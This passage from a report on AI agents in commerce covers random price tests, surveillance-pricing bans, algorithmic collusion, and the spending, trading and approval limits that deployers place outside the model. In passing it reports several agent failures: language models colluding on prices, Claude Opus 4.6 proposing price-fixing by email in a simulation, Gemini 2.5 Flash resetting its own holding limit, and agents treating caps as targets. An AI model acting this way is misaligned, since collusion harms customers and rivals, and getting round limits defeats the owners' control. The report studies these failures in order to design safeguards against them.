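Companies can also learn what customers will pay by charging them different prices at the same time. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative, a US think tank, published a study in which hundreds of volunteers put the same groceries into their Instacart baskets. About three-quarters of the products had more than one price, and the highest price for a product was up to 23% above the lowest. Instacart replied that the price tests were random and did not use personal data. Later that month, it stopped letting retailers run them.

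Random price tests are a good way to learn about demand because the groups of shoppers are alike apart from the price. If half of them pay 5% more and half pay 5% less, shoppers as a whole pay about the same as before. But shoppers in the higher-priced group pay extra because of the retailer's experiment, and they can't avoid this by shopping elsewhere because they don't know about it.

Most new rules cover a different practice, surveillance pricing, in which a company uses personal data to decide what to charge each customer. Since November 2025, New York State has required companies to disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price. EU law has required a similar notice since 2022. Shoppers can't tell from such a notice whether they are paying more than other people.

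Some governments have therefore moved on to banning surveillance pricing. New York City's council voted 44 to 5 for a ban in November 2026, a month after Seattle's became law (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*). Companies could be fined up to $1,000 per violation, with exceptions for genuine discounts and loyalty schemes. These rules may not cover the kind of test that Instacart described, because a purely random test doesn't use personal data.

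### Whether to regulate the algorithm, the price or the data

Clark and Ershov argue for examining the algorithm, because an agent can be tested, while a manager's plan to punish price cuts exists only in the manager's head. An authority could put the agent in a simulated market, cut a rival's price and see whether the agent retaliates, before any customer pays too much. The test would work well for algorithms like those in the Q-learning experiments. It might miss language models, which kept prices high in Fish and colleagues' experiment while hardly responding to price cuts. It could also penalise ordinary price matching.

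Keppo and colleagues prefer to judge the outcome. High prices hurt buyers whatever process produced them, and nobody can yet reliably explain why a language model chose a price. This approach would also cover the harm that Brown and MacKay describe, which involves no collusion. In *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), MacKay and Weinstein argue that such harm may be more widespread than collusion, because a single firm with a better algorithm can cause it. But it is hard to work out what the competitive price would have been. Two careful estimates of the overcharge on rents differ by a factor of nearly three, which is too uncertain to base a fine on.

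Limits on shared data are the easiest to enforce, since an inspector can check what goes into a program without understanding how it works. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, collusion weakened when one seller had less market data than the other, which gives some support for such limits. But the limits would also remove some of the benefit that renters got in the recession, and they would not cover prices that are already public. Germany publishes petrol prices so that drivers can find the cheapest station, and each station's software can use the same data to track rivals' prices.

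Data limits therefore suit markets where competitors share a supplier, as landlords did. For agents that learn separately, authorities would do better to monitor prices and test the agents wherever margins rise without an obvious cause. If they go after the most profitable seller, they could easily miss the one that pushed prices up. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulated a market with four sellers, each run by a different company's language model. Three of the models colluded, and the one that pushed prices up earned the least of the three because the others charged a few cents less and took its customers.

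## What limits a deployer should set

Regulators and courts mostly act after an agent has lost money or overcharged someone, so the deployer has to set the limits that apply beforehand. The table lists ten limits and the view that supports each: letting agents learn with real money ("live learning"), letting them explore only above a guaranteed floor ("testing first"), or limiting what other people lose ("others' losses"). The last column shows what has been measured and what is a judgment.

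| Limit | View that asks for it | Cost in lost learning | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A total budget for trials | Live learning; testing first | Rules out trials that cost more than the budget | Arithmetic; the amount is a judgment |
| A cap on each trial | Testing first | Hides the effect of large orders | Arithmetic |
| Less leverage in volatile markets | Testing first; others' losses | Little | Measurement, mostly with pretend money |
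| A cap on orders per minute | Testing first; others' losses | Rules out very fast strategies | Measured failures |
| An automatic stop after a set loss | Testing first | Sometimes stops a good agent | Arithmetic and recalculated past trades |
| A person's approval for irreversible actions | Testing first; others' losses | Delay | Judgment |
| An account that can trade but not withdraw | All three | Almost none | Judgment, supported by one large deployment |
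| A price floor and ceiling | Testing first (floor); others' losses (ceiling) | Demand outside the range stays unknown | Judgment |
| No contact with rivals about prices | Others' losses | None about demand | Law and one simulation |
| More capital only after preset evidence | Live learning; testing first | Time | Statistics; the size of each step is a judgment |

### Deciding in advance what trials may cost

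An exploration budget is the most a deployer is willing to lose on trials, and the deployer treats that money as spent from the first day. Setting the amount early makes it harder to decide, after a bad week, that one more trial will win the money back.

The mug shop earns about $40 a day at its usual price of $10. If nobody buys at $12, each day of the trial costs $40, so a week can cost up to $280. With a budget of $400, the shop can afford one such week, and a second only if the first cost $120 or less.

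A cap on each trial prevents a single bad idea from using up the whole budget. In trading, the deployer loses little information by keeping trials small, because a $100 purchase earns the same percentage return as a $10,000 one. Suppose slippage typically varies by 0.2 percentage points around an average of 0.1%. After 100 orders of $100 each, the deployer knows the average to within about 0.02 points and has lost about $10 to slippage. However, small orders can't show how far a large order would move the price.

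Tight caps on losses can sometimes stop an agent from learning anything. In the earlier two-curve example, telling the curves apart with 95% confidence could cost about 25 in lost revenue, whether the seller changed its price a lot or a little. A seller with a budget of 10 would lose that money and still not know which curve was right. The deployer should therefore estimate the cost of getting an answer before starting a trial, and skip the trial if the budget won't cover it.

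Some questions take a long time to answer, whatever the budget. Even a good trading strategy needs about four years of results to have a 50% chance of passing the usual statistical test. A few weeks of small live trades can reveal costs and faults, but they can't show that an agent beats the market.

### The most a runaway agent can lose

When an agent goes wrong and nobody is watching, it loses roughly

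loss per order × orders per minute × minutes until something halts it

Knight Capital lost about $115 per trade, at about 89,000 trades a minute, for 45 minutes. The total loss is the product of these three numbers, so cutting each to a tenth would cut the loss to a thousandth.

Suppose an agent with $10,000 gets stuck repeatedly buying and selling a thinly traded token, just as its owner goes to sleep for eight hours. Each $1,000 order loses 1%, or $10, to fees and slippage, and the agent sends 20 orders a minute. At $200 a minute, it empties the account in about 50 minutes.

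Now suppose that software outside the model caps each order at $200 and allows one order a minute. The agent loses $2 a minute, or $960 by morning. If the software also checks the account before each order and refuses new ones once the total loss reaches $300, trading ends after two and a half hours.

The formula leaves out later losses on anything the agent still holds when it stops. If the agent can't borrow and never holds more than $700 of tokens at current prices, those holdings can lose at most another $700. The worst case is then a loss of about $1,000, which the deployer can compare with its exploration budget before the agent places any orders.

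When an agent sets a shop's price below cost, the losses grow as fast as customers buy. Suppose the mugs cost $6 each, and at 11 p.m. the agent prices them at $1 instead of $10. A bargain-hunting website links to the offer, and customers buy three mugs a minute until staff arrive at 9 a.m. By then the shop has sold 1,800 mugs at a loss of $5 each, or $9,000 in total, and has to supply them or let down 1,800 customers.

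With a price floor of $7 and a rule against selling more than the 60 mugs in stock, the shop would sell 60 mugs for $3 less than usual and give up only $180. The agent's purchases need limits too. With a cap of $150 per order and $300 a week, it can't waste more than $300 in a week, even if everything it buys is useless. The weekly cap matters more than the cap per order, because an agent that forgets its earlier orders, as the Stockholm café's did, can repeat a small one many times.

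### How much of the account to stake

An account that loses 50% needs a gain of 100% to recover, because the gain has to come from half the money. In general, recovering from a loss of L takes a gain of L/(1 − L). GPT-5's account in Alpha Arena lost between 59% and 63%, so it would have needed to gain between 144% and 170% to recover.

For the same reason, a bet that gains money on average can shrink an account. Suppose each trade raises the account by 50% or cuts it by 40%, with equal probability. The average trade gains 5%, but one win followed by one loss turns $100 into $150 and then $90.

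The Kelly rule, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956, gives the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run. For a bet that wins or loses an amount equal to the stake, the best share of the account to stake is

f = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

where p is the probability of winning. At 60%, the rule says to stake 20%. The table shows typical growth per bet for different stakes.

| Share of the account staked | True chance of winning 60% | 55% | 50% |
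|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% | 0.4% | −0.1% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% | −0.5% |
| 20% | 2.0% | 0.0% | −2.0% |
| 40% | −0.2% | −4.4% | −8.3% |

The Kelly amount is the stake that maximizes long-run growth. Staking half of it keeps three-quarters of that growth, and staking double loses all of it. On even-money bets, an agent that estimates its win rate at 60% when it is really 55% would stake 20% of its capital instead of 10%, and its capital would not grow over time. Deployers often overestimate win rates because they tend to pick the strategy that did best in tests, which was probably partly lucky.

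The less precisely a deployer knows the agent's edge, its average profit per bet, the further below the Kelly stake the agent should bet. The best share of the Kelly stake is roughly t²/(1 + t²), where t is the true edge divided by the standard error of its estimate. For a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1, that share is about 4% after 17 days of results, 50% after a year and 80% after four years. The stake should be reduced further if the strategy was picked as the best of many.

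Most of the trading agents that companies have tested with real money showed no edge, and the Kelly stake for an agent without an edge is zero. Money given to such an agent pays for information and belongs in the exploration budget.

Leverage should also fall as volatility rises. For a position held over time, the Kelly leverage is the expected return above a safe asset divided by the square of the volatility. In DX Research Group's second fleet, the most volatile group of positions had 5.7 times the volatility of the calmest. For the same expected return, the Kelly leverage for the most volatile group would be about 1/32 of that for the calmest, but the agents' median leverage was 5 in both groups.

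Barton and colleagues recommend that the software placing orders reduce leverage as recent volatility rises, because asking the agents to assess their own risk didn't help. A simple version sets leverage so that a typical hourly price move costs 1% of the money behind the position. That gives leverage of about 3.2 in the calmest group and 0.6 in the most volatile. Liquidations made up only 3.2% of closed positions but caused 74% of gross losses, which strongly supports this limit.

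### Stopping after a set loss

An automatic stop responds only to losses, so it can halt a good agent that has had bad luck. Suppose a deployer halts an agent once it has lost 10% of its starting money, and the agent's returns have a standard deviation of 10% a year. If the agent earns 10% a year on average, the stop has about a 9% chance of halting it in the first year. The chance is 32% if the agent earns nothing on average and 67% if it loses 10% a year.

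A stop sometimes locks in a loss that would have reversed, as traders often object. But the money is gone whether or not the agent sells, so the decision to keep a position should depend on what the position is likely to earn from now on. When an agent has just lost much more than expected, its owner also has reason to doubt its forecasts.

The DX fleet's record gives some support to automatic exits. Barton and colleagues found that 43% of positions were up by at least 3% at some point in their first day, but about half of those still closed at a loss. They calculated the benefit of closing positions after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. About 60% of it came from avoiding liquidations, and positions that were not liquidated would also have done slightly better. Wider exit thresholds in the most volatile markets would have made results there worse by 0.69 percentage points. The estimates for these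 exits are based on past prices, so they leave out the poor prices that sellers can get when the market falls fast.

A stop on the whole account can block only the trades that add risk, as a firm's kill switch can, instead of selling everything.

The stop also has to work when the rest of the system fails. After a software quota left most of the new positions in a sample without automatic exits, Barton and colleagues proposed sending the purchase and its exit as a single instruction, so that neither goes through alone. Only a person should be able to restart the agent. Otherwise the agent may find a way to reset the count, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did with its limit on holding.

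### Why the limits belong outside the model

An agent can misread a limit that exists only in its instructions. Before DX Research Group launched its first fleet, Barton and colleagues ran tests in which they told agents to "allocate up to 33%" to a token. Some agents treated the ceiling as a target and kept trading to get back to it, paying fees each time. In the second fleet, agents often traded far more frequently than their owners' slider settings indicated, because the owners' written strategies required it.

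The vaults in the first fleet show how to divide permissions. The agent could propose a trade and explain it, but its key to the vault worked for only one action, swapping one approved token for another. The agent could not withdraw money, change the vault's settings or strategy, transfer ownership or use any other contract on the blockchain. A separate program checked the balance, the token, the trade's size and the slippage before submitting a trade. The owner could pause the agent, withdraw uninvested money and sell everything in an emergency.

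Even if a deployer removes an agent's right to withdraw funds, someone can still take them through a trade. For example, a stranger could create a token, own all of it and persuade the agent to buy $5,000 worth. A list of approved tokens blocks that purchase, and a slippage limit blocks sales far below the expected price.

The values chosen for the limits matter as much as their design. Owners could set the maximum trade anywhere from 5% to 100%, and the slippage limit from 0.1% to 50%. At the loosest settings, one order could use all the available money and lose half of it to slippage. Even a 5% cap on each trade mainly slows down how fast an agent invests. If each purchase used 5% of the original deposit, an agent that bought at every decision would be fully invested in under two hours, so the deployer also needs a limit on total holdings.

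In a separate company test, Barton and colleagues found that newer Claude models raised the share of correctly built cryptocurrency swaps from 87% to 96%, and improvements to the surrounding software raised it to 99.9%. The test measured only whether the swaps were valid, so it isn't evidence that they were wise trades.

A trade-only account would have prevented Lobstar Wilde's transfer, but also the small gifts that were part of its act. An agent that has to send money should use a separate wallet that holds only what the deployer can afford to lose that day.

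### When a person should approve

A person should approve actions that nobody can reliably undo, such as paying an unfamiliar supplier, transferring cryptocurrency, signing a lease or making a binding promise. A person already approved every purchase at Anthropic's shop, but the onion contract shows why promises need approval too.

The usual objection to requiring approval is that approvers come to approve everything. In Anthropic's shop, an agent acting as chief executive granted most of the requests it received, and a Citigroup trader dismissed 711 warnings with one click. Both cases suggest that adding an approver isn't enough.

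The best answer is for the agent to ask for approval less often, and only for irreversible actions. If an agent takes 300 actions a day and a careful check takes 30 seconds, checking them all takes two and a half hours. If only about 1% are irreversible, which is close to the share in Anthropic's data on tool calls, the approver gets three requests a day and can spend several minutes on each.

Software should also calculate the request's total in dollars from its own data, show it on the approval screen, and block the request if it can't calculate one. Citigroup's trader saw a reassuring number because the price feed was down. A deployer can test its approvers by occasionally including a request they should refuse. If they approve 8 out of 20 such requests, the deployer needs a tighter automatic limit. These remedies are sensible, but the evidence for them comes from only a handful of cases.

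### Limits that protect customers and rivals

The $7 floor in the mug example is deliberately only a little above cost, because a floor near the usual price of $10 would protect the shop's income but stop the agent from undercutting a rival. In pricing experiments, agents that explored too little often left prices high.

A price ceiling protects customers. If the shop sets it at $13, the agent can't charge $40 even if it concludes that nobody else is selling mugs this week. The shop won't learn about demand above $13 unless a person approves a trial at a higher price. The shop has to judge how high to set the ceiling, and that choice matters most where customers have few other places to buy.

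The shop can also refund the extra $2 to people who bought a mug at $12 during a trial. If it sells five mugs a day for a week, this costs $70. It should give the refunds after the trial, because customers who expect one will behave as if the price were $10. A refund doesn't help people who didn't buy a mug because of the higher price, so the shop should also keep the trial short.

Agents should have no way to contact rivals about prices. The deployer loses no information about demand, because it can still see rivals' public prices. It also avoids the explicit price-fixing that Claude Opus 4.6 proposed by email in a simulation. The ban should also cover indirect contact, such as a shared pricing service that uses rivals' private data. Blocking messages won't stop agents from separately learning to keep prices high, so the deployer still has to compare its margins with its costs and, if margins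 have risen, find out why.

### How payment systems express a spending limit

Payment companies have begun to build some of these limits into payments. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for signing in securely. The protocol uses signed permissions called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay.

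AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways to use mandates. If the user is present, they see the final basket and approve it. If not, they approve conditions beforehand, and the agent later signs for a purchase that meets them. In both cases, the user gives approval on a screen that no language model controls, and ordinary, predictable code has to check the mandate.

According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the conditions can include a price range, a total budget, a list of approved sellers, and how often and on which dates the agent may pay. In one example, the user allows up to $200 at a single shop for an hour, and the agent spends $199. For repeated purchases, whoever checks the budget has to add each new amount to what the agent has already spent.

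Deployers should test these limits before relying on them. AP2 defines the price range in whole cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50, which looks like dollars. A program that confused the two would set a limit 100 times too high or too low. Trying a purchase that the limit should reject would reveal the mistake.

Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) similarly requires each mandate to state an amount above which the payment fails, a currency, a description and an expiry time. The seller and quantity are optional. The sample request sets the threshold at $10,000 and leaves both optional fields empty, so a developer should fill them in and choose a much lower amount. Visa also ties the payment credentials to one agent, so no other agent can use them.

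Mastercard gives merchants a record of what the customer intended, including the contents of the basket, spending limits and how long the permission lasts. In March 2026 it published Verifiable Intent, the specification behind such records, for anyone to use. As Borthwick and Msebenzi (2026) describe them, the specification's conditions are much like AP2's and include budgets and approved sellers and items.

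Stripe offers a token that lets one seller charge a customer's payment method without seeing the card number. Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken* shows how to set the token's currency, maximum amount and expiry. The application or agent that creates the token chooses these values, so they mainly limit the seller. They limit the agent only if software outside the model sets them.

Coinbase developed x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services in cryptocurrency. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample that uses x402 for a purchase while the user is away. Checking the limits before payment is especially important with x402, because a settled cryptocurrency payment can't be disputed the way a card payment can.

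### What spending mandates leave uncovered

A signed permission can't by itself keep track of spending in several places. Suppose an agent has a $100 budget and tries to spend $80 at each of two shops at the same time. Each shop sees a valid permission and an amount below $100, but together they charge $160. *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) makes this point about shared budgets in general. Someone has to keep a single running total and reserve the money for each payment before it goes through.

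Separate limits for each seller also let the total an agent can spend rise with every new seller, even if nobody raises a limit. With a limit of $500 each, an agent can spend $5,000 across ten approved sellers and $5,500 across eleven. Dakota, a payments company, therefore requires an overall ceiling on the amount or number of payments before a customer can add a payee.

Borthwick and Msebenzi propose adding conditions about the outside world, such as whether a market is open or a wallet holds enough money. An agent can still have valid permission to buy something after the purchase has stopped making sense.

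Mandates also don't ensure a good deal. An agent that pays $199 for something available elsewhere for $120 has still kept to a $200 limit. AP2 leaves others to decide how the agent works out what the user wants, how to resolve disputes and how one agent may pass a mandate to another. The signed records can show what the user approved, which helps in a dispute, but that isn't enough to determine who pays. Spending mandates don't limit what happens after money reaches a trading account. A $1,000 mandate can cap the deposit, but the account needs its own limits on leverage and losses.

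### Raising capital in stages

When an agent has done well with $1,000, its owner is usually tempted to give it $10,000. Before each stage, the deployer should write down how much money the agent gets, how long the stage lasts, what result would justify more money and when to check for it. Barton and colleagues learned the value of a fixed date from one of their own analyses, in which anyone free to choose when to check could have called the same result a success or a failure. As they kept checking, its p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong, went from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277.

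They also compared agents with identical instructions and found their results differed by about $3,500. A deployer testing a new version should therefore run two copies of the old one, because an improvement smaller than the gap between the copies may be luck. The deployer should also measure its evidence in days rather than trades, since trades on the same day often depend on the same price moves.

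Profit is a poor reason for the early increases because it takes so long to distinguish from luck. Within a few weeks, though, the deployer can check that the limits reject the orders they should, the kill switch works, the agent's records match the broker's and trading costs are close to what the tests assumed. Passing these operational checks justifies a modest increase that the deployer could afford to lose, but it doesn't show that the agent will make money.

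Doubling the money at each stage is a reasonable rule, though no experiment has shown it to be the best. Large steps are risky partly because larger orders cost more per dollar traded. Under the square-root rule for price impact, doubling an order raises the cost per dollar by about 41%, and a tenfold increase more than triples it. If a strategy earns 0.3% per trade before impact costs, and those costs are 0.1%, it stops making money at nine times its original size.

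Each stage also has to last long enough for its results to come in. An agent that buys goods which take two months to sell shouldn't get more money after a good first month, because it has hardly sold anything yet. Zillow sped up its house purchases before it knew what the earlier houses would sell for.

A deployer should return the agent to a smaller stake whenever its model, instructions or tools change, because the earlier evidence came from a system that behaved differently. If the supplier updated the model every month, applying this rule strictly would keep the agent at the first stage forever. The deployer can shorten the repeated testing by replaying recorded situations and comparing the new version's decisions with the old one's, then running a brief live trial to check costs. A deployer that can't control when the supplier changes the model should keep the stake at a level it would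 accept for an untested agent.
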